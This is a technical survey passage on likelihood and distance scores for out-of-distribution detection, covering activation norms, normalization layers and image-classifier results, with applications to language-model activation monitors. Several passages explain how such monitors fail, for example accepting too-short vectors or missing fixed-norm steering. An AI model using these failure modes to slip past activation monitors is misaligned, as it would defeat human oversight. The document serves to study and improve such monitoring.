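A density measures probability per unit of volume. Write h = ru, with radius r and unit vector u. A small range of radii and directions around h covers a volume proportional to $r^{d-1}$, so the joint density of radius and direction is $p(r,u) = r^{d-1}p(h)$. Taking logarithms gives

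$$\log p(h) = \log p(r,u) - (d-1)\log r.$$

With d = 4,096, a 1 percent change in r changes the last term by about 41 nats. A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, so one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7.

For a standard Gaussian, log p(h) is −r²/2 plus a constant. Moving from r = 64 to r = 64.64 lowers it by (64.64² − 64²)/2 ≈ 41.2 nats, so the density p(h) falls by a factor of nearly 10¹⁸. The density of the radius itself falls by only 0.4 nats, a factor of 1.5, because the larger volume at the larger radius offsets almost all of the drop in p(h). The table gives both quantities relative to r = 64.

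| Norm | Log-density of the vector | Log-density of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (half) | +1,536 | −1,302 |
| 60.8 (5% shorter) | +199.7 | −10.4 |
| 63.36 (1% shorter) | +40.8 | −0.4 |
| 64.64 (1% longer) | −41.2 | −0.4 |
| 67.2 (5% longer) | −209.9 | −10.1 |

For any Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions with an invertible covariance, not just the standard Gaussian, lengthening the samples by 1 percent lowers their log-density by at least 41 nats on average.

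Log-density also varies between ordinary samples, with a standard deviation of √(d/2), or 45 nats, under the standard Gaussian, so a 1 percent change in norm is unremarkable. If the norms have a coefficient of variation of 8 percent, which is typical of the last prompt token in Llama models, the standard deviation under an isotropic Gaussian (one with equal variance in all directions) rises to about 330 nats. A change of direction then has to move the score by hundreds of nats to be noticeable.

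Because the density is highest at the mean, a threshold that rejects the 1 percent of samples with the lowest density accepts every vector with a norm below about 65.6, including the zero vector. Averaging can accidentally produce vectors that are far too short. The average of 100 independent samples has a norm of about 6.4, and its log-density is about 2,030 nats higher than that of a typical sample. Someone who averages activations over the tokens of a text and scores the result with a density fitted to single tokens could therefore get a high score for a vector unlike any the model produces.

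If the activations share a large mean, as raw activations at a single position often do, the relevant distance is the distance from that mean. Vectors close to the mean then receive too high a density, while a vector near the origin receives a low density because it is far from the data.

### Testing for typicality

The obvious remedy is to reject scores that are too high as well as scores that are too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a statistical test. It uses the entropy H of the distribution, which is the average of −log p(x) over its samples. The typical set contains the sequences of N samples for which

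$$\Big|-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n) - H\Big| \le \epsilon,$$

where ϵ is a small tolerance. For a single vector and a standard Gaussian, the condition reduces to ½|r² − d| ≤ ϵ. The typical set is then a thin shell around radius √d, and the test checks whether the norm is ordinary.

In practice, the test estimates H by averaging −log p over the training data. It then computes the same average over a batch of M new inputs and measures the gap between the two. To see how large the gap is for ordinary inputs, it repeatedly draws batches of M inputs from held-out data and computes the gap for each. It flags the new batch if its gap is larger than 99 percent of the held-out gaps.

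Held-out data matter for setting the threshold because one derived from the Gaussian formula would be far too strict for real activations. In 4,096 dimensions, the formula's 99 percent band extends about 2.8 percent on either side of the expected norm. If the norms of ordinary activations have a coefficient of variation of 8 percent, roughly 70 percent of them would fall outside that band.

Nalisnick and colleagues worked with images, where one-sided thresholds were already known to fail. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, can assign a higher density to images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to its own training images. The table shows how often their test flagged batches from the wrong dataset when the model was Glow. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that turns data into Gaussian noise by invertible steps and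 so provides an exact density.

| Trained on | Tested on | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (digits) | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

False alarms stayed at or below 2 percent in these runs. But much of the success comes from batching, since averaging M independent scores divides their standard deviation by √M. A monitor that must score one activation at a time can't use this averaging, and averaging over neighbouring tokens of one text doesn't give the same reduction because their scores aren't independent.

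*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) tested single images. It used AUROC to measure how well a score ranks anomalous images above ordinary ones, with 0.5 as chance level. With a plain Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10, a one-sided threshold scored 0.02 on SVHN, so it ranked the anomalous image below the ordinary one in almost every pair. A two-sided test, based on the distance from the median log-likelihood, scored 0.76. On CelebA, a set of portraits, the two-sided test scored lower than the one-sided test, 0.69 against 0.77. A two-sided test allows for deviations in both directions, so it has less power against anomalies that do have low density.

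The result for the plain Gaussian also shows that a fitted mean and covariance are enough to produce the inverted ranking, without a deep network.

Some failures remain even with large batches. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CelebA, the log-likelihoods of CIFAR images had almost the same distribution as those of the CelebA portraits, so no test based on likelihood alone could separate them. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 flagged only about 20 percent of batches from CIFAR-100, even with 150 images per batch. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets share no classes. More likely, their photographs are similar enough at the pixel level that Glow assigns them similar densities.

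### Objections to typicality, and later work

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, doubt that typicality explains the image results. They argue that the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs should never produce a house number, even with unlimited samples. A perfect model would therefore give house numbers a density of zero, and the high density that trained models give them is an estimation error. If the two distributions did overlap, no test could separate them perfectly, and a wrong model could detect anomalies better than the right one. They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice among the many sets that hold nearly all the probability.

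In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) doubt the claim that the distributions don't overlap, because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images would make both densities positive everywhere.

Which explanation applies to activations depends on where they are measured. If raw activations were exactly Gaussian, the true density would still be highest at the mean, so a better model wouldn't help. After RMSNorm and before the gain, a vector of norm 32 can't occur in a 4,096-dimensional model. A Gaussian that gives it a high density is wrong there, and checking the norm would catch the error.

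Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no test on single inputs can beat chance against every possible alternative. Any test reduces the input to one number, and some other distribution always produces the same values of that number. Wang and colleagues give an example for the typicality test, using vectors whose first two coordinates lie on a circle of radius √2 and are repeated in every later pair. The norm is always √d, so the test accepts these vectors although they vary in only one dimension. The test also misses steering at a fixed norm when the fitted density is an isotropic Gaussian centred at the origin, because that density depends only on the norm.

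Wang and colleagues propose a test that removes the correlations expected in ordinary images, then checks for remaining correlations between pixels at fixed distances. It had the best average rank in their comparison. It doesn't carry over directly to activations, because their coordinates have no natural order and so no equivalent of neighbouring pixels.

Le Lan and Dinh's main objection, that a density depends on the coordinates used to express it, applies to both kinds of threshold. In the coordinates (r, u), a standard Gaussian has its highest density at r = √(d − 1), so a one-sided threshold would reject short vectors without any typicality test. A different change of coordinates spreads the distribution evenly over a cube, where all points have the same density and neither kind of test can reject any of them. Le Lan and Dinh also construct transformations that leave the overall distribution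 unchanged but exchange the densities of an ordinary and an anomalous point. A likelihood score therefore always depends on a choice of coordinates, and the user needs a reason for that choice.

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) try to measure the missing volume. Probability is density times volume, so a region with high density can still hold little probability if its volume is small. For example, a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions might have a flat component that holds 99 percent of the probability, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.001, and a needle-shaped component that holds 1 percent, with standard deviations of 1, 0.001 and 0.001. The needle's peak density is about ten times that of the flat component, even though samples from the needle are rare. Their method therefore accepts an input only if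 its density is high and the model's distribution around it also extends in enough directions.

Other methods use the radius itself. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) describes a score for normalizing flows, |‖z‖ − √d|, where z is the Gaussian vector the flow produces from the input. Nalisnick and colleagues tried a version of this with the flow trained on FashionMNIST. It flagged 96 percent of NotMNIST pairs but none of the MNIST batches, even at M = 25. They suggest that the flow doesn't make z truly Gaussian, and that the norm of z lacks the full likelihood's information about local changes of volume. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes another score, the length of the gradient of log p. For a standard Gaussian the gradient is −h, so this score is also the radius. *SCOPED* (2025) brings typicality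 tests for single inputs to diffusion models.

It isn't clear how often a one-sided threshold fails outside images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, scored 47 tabular datasets with the plain likelihood of a flow and obtained an average AUROC of 0.86, the best of 14 methods. They also tested embeddings of images and text from pretrained networks, which are closer to the activations discussed here. The same method scored 0.95 on CIFAR-10 embeddings, 0.76 on news articles and 0.50 on IMDB film reviews. They attribute the rarity of failures in tabular data to its fewer dimensions and weaker correlations.

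Their definition of failure is lenient, however. A case counts as a failure only if most competing methods do better than the flow and all of those do so by a clear margin. On one dataset the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, yet the case didn't count, partly because one of the methods that beat the flow did so by only 0.0002. The AUROC values are better evidence, and they suggest that a one-sided likelihood can work on embeddings, at least when the anomalies don't lie unusually close to the mean.

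### Likelihoods before and after normalization

For an invertible transformation, the Jacobian determinant gives the correction needed to convert the density before the transformation into the density after it, because it measures how much the transformation changes volumes. Normalization has no such correction because it maps many vectors to the same point. For example, RMSNorm without epsilon sends h and 1.01h to the same point, although their log-densities under the standard Gaussian differ by about 41 nats if h has norm 64. The density of the normalized vector combines the raw densities at all radii in its direction.

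The two densities also have different reference measures. The density of raw activations is per unit volume in d dimensions, while the density of normalized activations is per unit area on a sphere with d − 1 dimensions for RMSNorm and d − 2 for LayerNorm. The values also depend on the choice of scale. Doubling all raw activations and refitting the Gaussian lowers every log-density by 4,096·log 2 ≈ 2,839 nats without changing any ranking. For the same normalized activations, the log-density per unit area is about 17,000 nats lower on a sphere of radius 64 than on the unit sphere. A higher average log-likelihood after normalization therefore doesn't show that a model fits better than before. One can instead compare detection performance, such as AUROC or the share of anomalies caught at the same false-alarm rate.

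Normalized activations should be modeled with a density on the sphere, but an ordinary Gaussian can still rank them (with LayerNorm, after dropping the null direction). Restricted to the sphere, the Gaussian differs from a Fisher–Bingham density only by a constant factor, so both rank points the same way. This factor matters when a user fits a separate Gaussian to each class and compares their values, because it differs between classes.

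If none of the gain's entries is zero, the step from normalized to scaled activations is invertible. Refitting the Gaussian to the scaled activations then shifts every log-density by the same amount, −Σ log|γᵢ|, so their ranking by likelihood stays the same.

Normalization removes the radius from the score, but a vector on the sphere can still have high density without being typical. In the earlier von Mises–Fisher example, the cosine between a sample and the mean direction is typically 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. A vector that points exactly along the mean direction has a cosine some 48 standard deviations above the typical value, yet its log-density is roughly 1,360 nats higher than that of a typical sample. A one-sided threshold would accept this vector, so the case for a two-sided test still holds after normalization, with the test applied to the direction instead of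 the norm.

### When the radius cancels

Some detectors compare two densities at the same point. If A is a model of ordinary activations and B a model of some broader background, the polar form gives

$$\log\frac{p_A(h)}{p_B(h)} = \log\frac{p_A(r,u)}{p_B(r,u)},$$

because the term (d − 1) log r appears in both densities and drops out. Le Lan and Dinh point out that such a ratio is the same in any coordinates related by an invertible map.

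In the best-known example, *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) trains one model on FashionMNIST images and a background model on perturbed copies of them. The first model's likelihood alone detects MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.091, largely because digits contain more empty background. The ratio of the two models' likelihoods reaches 0.996. If each model's density is a background factor times a foreground factor, and the background factors are equal, the ratio depends only on the foreground.

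For activations, the norm can act as the background, but it cancels completely only if both models give it the same distribution. Suppose A is a standard Gaussian and B is a Gaussian of the same shape with standard deviation σ. Increasing the norm by 1 percent from 64 then changes the log-ratio by 41.2·(1 − 1/σ²) nats, which is zero when σ = 1 and 7 nats when σ = 1.1. Training the background model on activations with added noise, by analogy with the perturbed images, can easily cause such a mismatch because the noise makes the vectors longer. Noise of 0.46 standard deviations per coordinate is enough to give σ = 1.1. Rescaling each noisy vector to its original norm would avoid the problem.

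*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) also criticizes the image method for requiring both models to capture the background equally well. *Resultant* (2024) shows that a ratio isn't guaranteed to improve on the plain likelihood. On average, it helps only if the background model gives higher likelihoods to anomalous inputs than to ordinary ones. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a ratio that used an image compressor as the background did well in most cases, but its score fell to 0.39 when CIFAR-10 images were the anomalies for a model trained on TinyImageNet. Using a ratio also means guessing what anomalies look like, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath note that the ratio is the optimal test only when that guess is correct.

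Ratios can survive normalization too, under one condition. The ratio factorizes as

$$\frac{p_A(h)}{p_B(h)} = \frac{p_A(u)}{p_B(u)}\cdot\frac{p_A(r\mid u)}{p_B(r\mid u)}.$$

If, for each direction, both models give the norm the same distribution, the last factor is 1, and the ratio for the raw activation equals the ratio for its RMSNorm output. Otherwise, the last factor measures how much of the raw score comes from the norm.

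### What to report with a likelihood score

A log-likelihood for an activation is hard to interpret without details of where the activation was measured and which reference measure was used. The measuring point includes the layer, the choice of tokens, and whether the vector is raw, normalized or scaled. The reference measure is volume or area, stated with the number of dimensions left after removing any null directions. *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026), a particle-physics analysis, sets a good example by specifying that it scores standardized input features and checking that scoring in the flow's latent space gives nearly the same ranking, with a rank correlation above 0.99. A check of this kind shows whether the choice of coordinates affects the result.

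The user may have divided out the norm, modelled it separately or left it in the density. With raw activations, it is best to report separate scores for the radius and the direction, because ordinary variation in the norm can mask a large change in direction when the two scores are summed.

Finally, a report should specify whether the test is one-sided or two-sided and what data was used to set the threshold. A test with a single threshold can still be two-sided. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that monitors how the last token's activation changes from layer to layer. For each layer, the method computes a distance from the average change, which is equivalent to a Gaussian log-density with independent coordinates. It then standardizes these distances, combines them using an estimate of their covariance,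 and flags an input if the total is too high. The use of a covariance suggests that the combination is quadratic. If it is, an unusually small distance raises the total just as an unusually large one does, so the method also catches activations that are too close to the mean.

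## Distance scores before and after normalization

The log-density of a Gaussian is a constant minus half the squared distance from the mean, measured in units of the data's spread. Many detectors therefore use a distance instead of the density, and flag an activation when it is too far from those of ordinary inputs. Some distances depend on the activation's norm, so normalizing first can change which inputs a detector flags.

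### Four distance scores

Let x be a new activation and m a reference point, such as the mean activation on ordinary inputs. Let Σ be the covariance of the activations on ordinary inputs.

| Score | Formula | Depends on the norm of x | Effect of gain and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | ‖x − m‖ | Yes | The gain multiplies the squared difference in coordinate i by γᵢ²; the bias cancels |
| Cosine | 1 − x·m / (‖x‖‖m‖) | No | Both change the angles |
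| Nearest neighbour | Distance from x to the k-th closest stored activation | Only if the distance is Euclidean | As for the distance it uses |
| Mahalanobis (squared) | (x − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) | Yes | None, if Σ and m are refitted and no γᵢ is zero |

If x and y both have norm R, expanding the square gives

$$\|x-y\|^2 = R^2 + R^2 - 2\,x\cdot y = 2R^2(1-\cos\theta),$$

where θ is the angle between them. On a sphere, the Euclidean distance is therefore an increasing function of the cosine distance, and both rank neighbours in the same order. A nearest-neighbour search over normalized activations gives the same result with either.

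When m is the mean of several points on the sphere, it lies inside the sphere, and its squared distance from x becomes R² + ‖m‖² − 2R‖m‖cos θ. Cosine and Euclidean distance still give the same ranking with a single mean, but they may not with one mean per class, because a tightly clustered class has a mean with a larger norm. Suppose R = 1, class A has a mean of norm 0.9 at a cosine of 0.8 to x, and class B has a mean of norm 0.4 at a cosine of 0.85. Then x is closer to B by cosine but closer to A by squared Euclidean distance (0.37 against 0.48).

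The Mahalanobis distance divides the deviation along each principal axis of Σ by the standard deviation along that axis, so it can rank points differently from Euclidean distance and cosine similarity even on a sphere. For example, the points (0.2, 0, 0.98) and (0, 0.2, 0.98) have the same norm and the same cosine with the third axis. If ordinary activations vary independently around a mean on that axis, with a standard deviation of 0.2 along the first axis and 0.05 along the second, the deviation of 0.2 adds 1 to the first point's squared Mahalanobis distance and 16 to the second's.

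The learned gain affects the scores very differently. The LayerNorm outputs (√2, 0, −√2, 0) and (√2, −√2, 0, 0) are at a distance of 2 and have a cosine of 0.5. A gain of (2, 1, 1, 1) leaves the distance at 2, because the vectors agree in the stretched coordinate, but raises the cosine to 0.8. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't change at all. If Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains, the covariance after the gain is ΓΣΓ, and

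$$\big(\Gamma(y-m)\big)^\top(\Gamma\Sigma\Gamma)^{-1}\,\Gamma(y-m) = (y-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-m).$$

With LayerNorm, the covariance is singular, and this holds once the detector drops the null direction. It fails if the detector first keeps only a few principal components or adds a constant to the diagonal of the covariance, because the gain changes the effect of those steps.

### Feature norms in image classifiers

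*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), a paper on image recognition, contains the most thorough comparison of raw and normalized distance scores. Müller and Hein asked why the Mahalanobis distance detects unfamiliar images very well with some networks and poorly with others of similar accuracy. They used the pre-logit feature, which is the input vector to a classifier's last linear layer.

The standard method computes a mean feature for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a single covariance matrix shared by all classes. It scores an image by the distance from its features to the nearest class mean. This assumes that the features of each class are Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class.

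Under these assumptions, the norms within a class should be similar. Müller and Hein prove this with Chebyshev's inequality and the thin-shell formula for the variance of the squared norm. They also sampled from Gaussians fitted to the 1,024-dimensional features of SwinV2-B, a vision transformer. The sampled norms varied little, but the norms of the real training features varied strongly, both between and within classes, and had heavy tails.

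The equal-covariance assumption failed too. The deviation score is the squared relative difference between a class's variance and the shared variance, averaged over random directions. For SwinV2-B it was 0.26, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared variance by about 51 percent. Dividing every feature by its norm lowered the score to 0.12, a typical difference of about 35 percent.

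The distance used as the detection score also increased with the feature norm, whether or not the image belonged to an ImageNet class. To confirm this, Müller and Hein multiplied the features of the unfamiliar images by a factor and left those of the ordinary images unchanged. The detector caught every unfamiliar image at a factor of 2 and missed them all at about 0.5. It also missed them all at 0, where their features had all become the zero vector. Short vectors escape detection for the reason given in the previous section. A training feature's squared distance from its own class mean averages exactly 1,024 here, so the zero vector looks ordinary if any class mean is within about 32 standard deviations of the origin.

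### What dividing by the norm changed

Mahalanobis++ divides each feature by its norm, then fits the means and covariance and computes distances as before. Müller and Hein tested it on 44 ImageNet models and five sets of unfamiliar images. They set the threshold to accept 95 percent of ordinary images and reported the false-positive rate, the share of unfamiliar images also accepted. The table shows this rate averaged over the five sets and for NINCO alone, whose creators removed images that contain ImageNet classes.

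| Model | Five sets, raw | Five sets, normalized | NINCO, raw | NINCO, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 27.8% | 18.8% | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| DeiT3-B16 | 39.8% | 32.5% | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| ViT-B16-augreg2 | 54.2% | 38.2% | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| ViT-B16-augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-L16-augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% | 24.2% | 28.9% |
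| ResNet50 | 49.5% | 52.0% | 69.9% | 61.0% |
| Mean of all 44 models | 42.5% | 34.9% | 53.8% | 42.9% |

All the models in the table except ResNet50 were pretrained on a larger dataset, ImageNet-21k, before their final training on ImageNet. The mean improvement over the five sets is about 7.6 points, or 6.6 without a ResNet-50 that improved from 95.5 to 44.5 percent. That model was trained with a contrastive loss, which compares normalized features and so does not constrain their norms.

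Normalization did not improve the five-set average for three models. Two of them are vision transformers trained with augreg, a tuned mixture of data augmentation and regularization. Their feature norms already varied about as little as expected under a Gaussian and showed no correlation with the distance score. ViT-B16-augreg also had a deviation score of only 0.05, and normalization did not change it. ViT-B16-augreg2 started from the same ImageNet-21k checkpoint but used different learning rates and augmentations in its final training. Its norms varied widely, and normalization reduced its false-positive rate by 16 points. The final stage of training can therefore determine whether a model's norms vary this little, even when the architecture and pretraining are the same.

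ResNet50, the third exception, improved on the two sets most similar to ImageNet, where the average rate fell from 75.5 to 65.4 percent. It did worse on the three less similar sets, where the rate rose from 32.2 to 43.0 percent. In this model, the norm seems to have helped the detector recognize images that were very different from the training data.

Müller and Hein also tested 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as noise and plain colours, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10 percent of the images. Normalization reduced the failures from 5 to 0 for ConvNeXtV2-B, from 10 to 0 for SwinV2-B and from 14 to 0 for a transformer pretrained with CLIP. These are favourable examples, since 20 of the 39 models in the full results still failed at least one test after normalization. Among models trained on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B only improved from 16 failures to 15, and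 DeiT3-B16 went from 14 to 15.

Müller and Hein say that normalized features satisfy the Gaussian assumption better. Their evidence is a set of plots comparing the features' quantiles with a Gaussian's along three directions per model, which do show much lighter tails. But a vector of fixed norm can't be jointly Gaussian, so the improvement is in individual directions and in how closely the class variances match.

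Müller and Hein also counted the classes in which the detector wrongly rejected at least one ordinary image. The number rose from 634 to 728 after normalization. They compare this with an ideal of 1,000, but each class has 50 test images, so rejecting 5 percent of all images at random would affect only about 920 classes. The remaining gap is therefore smaller than they suggest, though the shared covariance still fits some classes much better than others.

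Removing the norm is only part of the reason Mahalanobis++ succeeds. Comparison with other scores that ignore the norm shows that using the covariance to weight directions by their spread also matters a great deal, even on a sphere. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, Mahalanobis++ had a false-positive rate of 31.3 percent, compared with 45.9 percent for the highest cosine with any class vector and 57.2 percent for the distance to the 1,000th nearest normalized training feature. In 42 of the 44 models, no cosine-based method beat Mahalanobis++ on NINCO.

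### Relative distances and partial normalization

Ren and colleagues had proposed another correction in 2021, the relative Mahalanobis distance. They fit one more Gaussian to all the ordinary features, regardless of class, and subtract the distance to that Gaussian from the distance to each class. The result is, up to a constant, a log-likelihood ratio of the kind discussed in the previous section.

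Subtracting the distance to the overall Gaussian from the distance to the class Gaussian emphasizes directions that distinguish the classes. In a direction where all classes have the same mean, the overall variance equals the within-class variance, and the two terms cancel. If the class means are spread out enough to make the overall variance four times the within-class variance, and a point deviates equally from the class mean and the overall mean, its deviation keeps three quarters of its contribution. A long vector is far from both Gaussians, so the subtraction also removes part of the norm's effect.

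In Müller and Hein's experiments, the relative distance was a weak substitute for normalization. On raw features, it lowered the mean false-positive rate from 42.5 to 41.8 percent over the five sets, and from 53.8 to 49.2 percent on NINCO. On normalized features, it was worse than the ordinary distance over the five sets (38.9 against 34.9 percent) and about equal on NINCO. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that the relative distance helped in most settings, especially in models pretrained on other data but not fine-tuned on ImageNet.

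Janiak and colleagues also tried normalizing only partly, by replacing each feature x with

$$\phi_\beta(x) = \frac{x}{\|x\|^\beta}.$$

Here β is an adjustable exponent, unrelated to LayerNorm's bias. Setting it to 0 leaves the features raw, and setting it to 1 puts them on the unit sphere. The new norm is ‖x‖^(1−β), so β = 0.5 turns a norm of 16 into 4 and roughly halves a small coefficient of variation. Values between 0 and 1 move raw features closer to the unit sphere, although the paper describes values below 1 as pushing norms away from it. The best β depended strongly on the model and the dataset.

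They propose choosing β from ordinary data alone. For each candidate, they multiply the local intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of directions in which a feature's neighbours spread out) by the steepness with which the variances within a class fall from largest to smallest. They choose the β with the smallest product and report that this usually beats both raw features and full normalization. If so, the norm contains useful information in many models, even though the Mahalanobis distance gives it too much weight.

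The benefit also depends on the dataset. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on networks trained in several ways on four small and medium-sized image datasets. Mahalanobis++ beat the raw Mahalanobis distance in 93 percent of comparisons with VGG-13, a convolutional network, and in 61 percent with fine-tuned vision transformers. But it was rarely in the top group of statistically indistinguishable scores. On ImageNet, it was the single best score in 34 percent of cases, more often than any other score, while the raw distance was best in 6 percent.

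On CIFAR-100, one of these smaller datasets, normalization lowered the mean false-positive rate over eight models by 8.4 points, slightly more than the 7.6 points on ImageNet. These averages come from Müller and Hein and don't support their claim that normalization helps less on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet. The difference between the benchmarks may lie in how strong the competing scores are.

Results also differ on whether low-variance directions, which the Mahalanobis distance weights most heavily, help or harm detection. In a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, Janiak and colleagues found that the best detection came mainly from these directions. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that removing these directions first improved the distance's performance in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks. Either choice therefore needs to be tested on the model being used.

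### Where the features sit relative to the final LayerNorm

Norms vary a lot in Swin, ConvNeXt and ViT models, even though all of them end with a LayerNorm. Müller and Hein don't discuss where their features sit relative to it, but by their definition the features come after the final LayerNorm, with its gain and bias applied. They divide a network into a feature extractor and a linear layer, and LayerNorm isn't linear, so a LayerNorm in front of the linear layer belongs to the extractor.

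Swin, ConvNeXt and ViT differ in how they combine the vectors for different parts of the image. The copy of Swin in the open-source library Towhee applies the final LayerNorm at each position, averages the results and passes the average to the classifier. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a "residual-post-norm" method in Swin V2, which normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. The final steps stay the same. The standard ConvNeXt averages first and then applies LayerNorm to the average. The standard ViT applies LayerNorm and passes the vector of a single extra token to the classifier, though some variants average over positions.

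In a standard ViT or ConvNeXt, the vector has norm √d just before the gain, so only the gain and bias can make the norms differ. Suppose the gain is 3 for a tenth of the coordinates and 1 for the rest. A vector whose squared length is spread evenly over the coordinates has norm 1.34√d after the gain. One with half its squared length in the high-gain coordinates has norm 2.24√d, which is two thirds larger.

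In Swin, averaging adds a second source of variation. If n vectors of norm R have an average pairwise cosine of c, the norm of their mean is

$$R\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\,c}{n}}.$$

With 100 positions, the feature's length is 0.46R for c = 0.2 and 0.78R for c = 0.6. An image therefore gets a longer feature when its parts produce more similar vectors.

This casts doubt on one of Müller and Hein's explanations, that plain-coloured images have small features because they cause small activations throughout the network. In a network that ends with LayerNorm, the division would cancel such a difference in scale. Averaging over positions doesn't explain the short features either, because the vectors at different positions of a plain image should mostly be similar. In these models, it is more likely that plain images produce vectors in directions where the gain and bias leave them short.

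The gain and bias don't change the Mahalanobis distance, so in a ConvNeXt the score computed from the features equals the score computed from the same vectors before the gain and bias, when they all have norm √d (apart from epsilon). ConvNeXtV2-L's false-positive rate of 34.6 percent on NINCO is therefore also the rate for activations that lie on a sphere, which shows that a fixed norm doesn't make the Mahalanobis distance reliable.

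Dividing by the norm after the gain lowered the rate to 18.4 percent, whereas dividing before the gain would change nothing. The improvement must therefore come from using the norm after the gain, which gives more weight to coordinates with large gains. One could test whether the learned gain matters by randomly permuting its entries before dividing. If the improvement disappeared, the learned weighting of the coordinates would be responsible.

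Division after LayerNorm doesn't fully remove the norm, either. The coordinates of a normalized activation sum to zero, so every feature z satisfies

$$\sum_i \frac{z_i}{\gamma_i} = \sum_i \frac{\beta_i}{\gamma_i}.$$

The right-hand side is a constant that is the same for all inputs. Dividing z by its norm turns the left-hand side into that constant divided by ‖z‖, so a detector can still recover the original norm from this one direction unless the constant is zero. Mahalanobis++ then treats the norm as one of about a thousand measurements. A feature vector with an unusually small norm stands out in that direction, which may partly explain why normalization helped with the noise tests.

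### The norm as a sign of unfamiliar input

Other researchers want to keep the norm because they consider it a useful signal. Park and colleagues argued in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) that the norm of the pre-logit feature is equivalent to a confidence score and is typically smaller for unfamiliar inputs. Training may explain this difference. A class score is the dot product of the feature with a weight vector, so lengthening the feature widens the gaps between scores. Once the network classifies a training image correctly, lengthening that image's feature reduces the loss further. Images outside the training set don't contribute to the loss, so training doesn't directly lengthen their features.

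*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses the norm directly as the detection score. Not every block of a network gives a useful norm, so the method creates artificial unfamiliar images from ordinary ones and picks the block with the largest ratio of ordinary-image norms to artificial-image norms. The paper concedes that unrecognizable or adversarial images can also activate a network strongly, so they could pass as familiar.

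Müller and Hein reply that the pattern isn't general, and they note that the earlier observations came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. In the pretrained models they examined, natural images from NINCO often had larger feature norms than ImageNet images, and the images with smaller norms were mainly noise and other synthetic images. A detector that flags only small feature norms would therefore miss many natural images.

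The raw Mahalanobis distance has the opposite problem, because it tends to flag long features and accept short ones. ResNet50's losses on the less familiar image sets suggest that the norm can still be informative in some models, which is another reason to score it separately from the direction.

*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) gives a different reason for removing the norm: a perfect picture of a cat shouldn't count as unfamiliar because its feature has an unusually large norm. The paper trained normalizing flows on raw and on normalized features of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The likelihood showed no correlation with the norm for raw features, but it correlated strongly with the original norm for normalized features, even though the flow never received that norm. In that classifier, features in common directions tend to have larger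 norms, so the direction alone contains some of the information about confidence that the norm provides.

### Distance scores on language models

Detectors for language models apply the same distances to hidden activations, and some already ignore the norm. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) compared ordinary prompts with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It used correlation distance, which is the cosine distance between vectors after subtracting each vector's own mean. LayerNorm without its gain and bias would leave this distance unchanged. In the outputs of the last block, the average distance was 0.333 between ordinary and jailbreak prompts and 0.167 between ordinary prompts. The two kinds of prompt clearly differ in direction, but average distances between groups don't measure how often the detector would misjudge a single prompt.

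*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations, applies LayerNorm to each layer's activation and then computes the cosine distance between neighbouring layers. The stated purpose of the normalization is to reduce differences in scale between layers. Cosine distance does not depend on scale, so dividing by the standard deviation is unnecessary for this step. Only the mean subtraction, gain and bias can change the result. The division can still matter if another part of the detector uses the normalized vectors directly.

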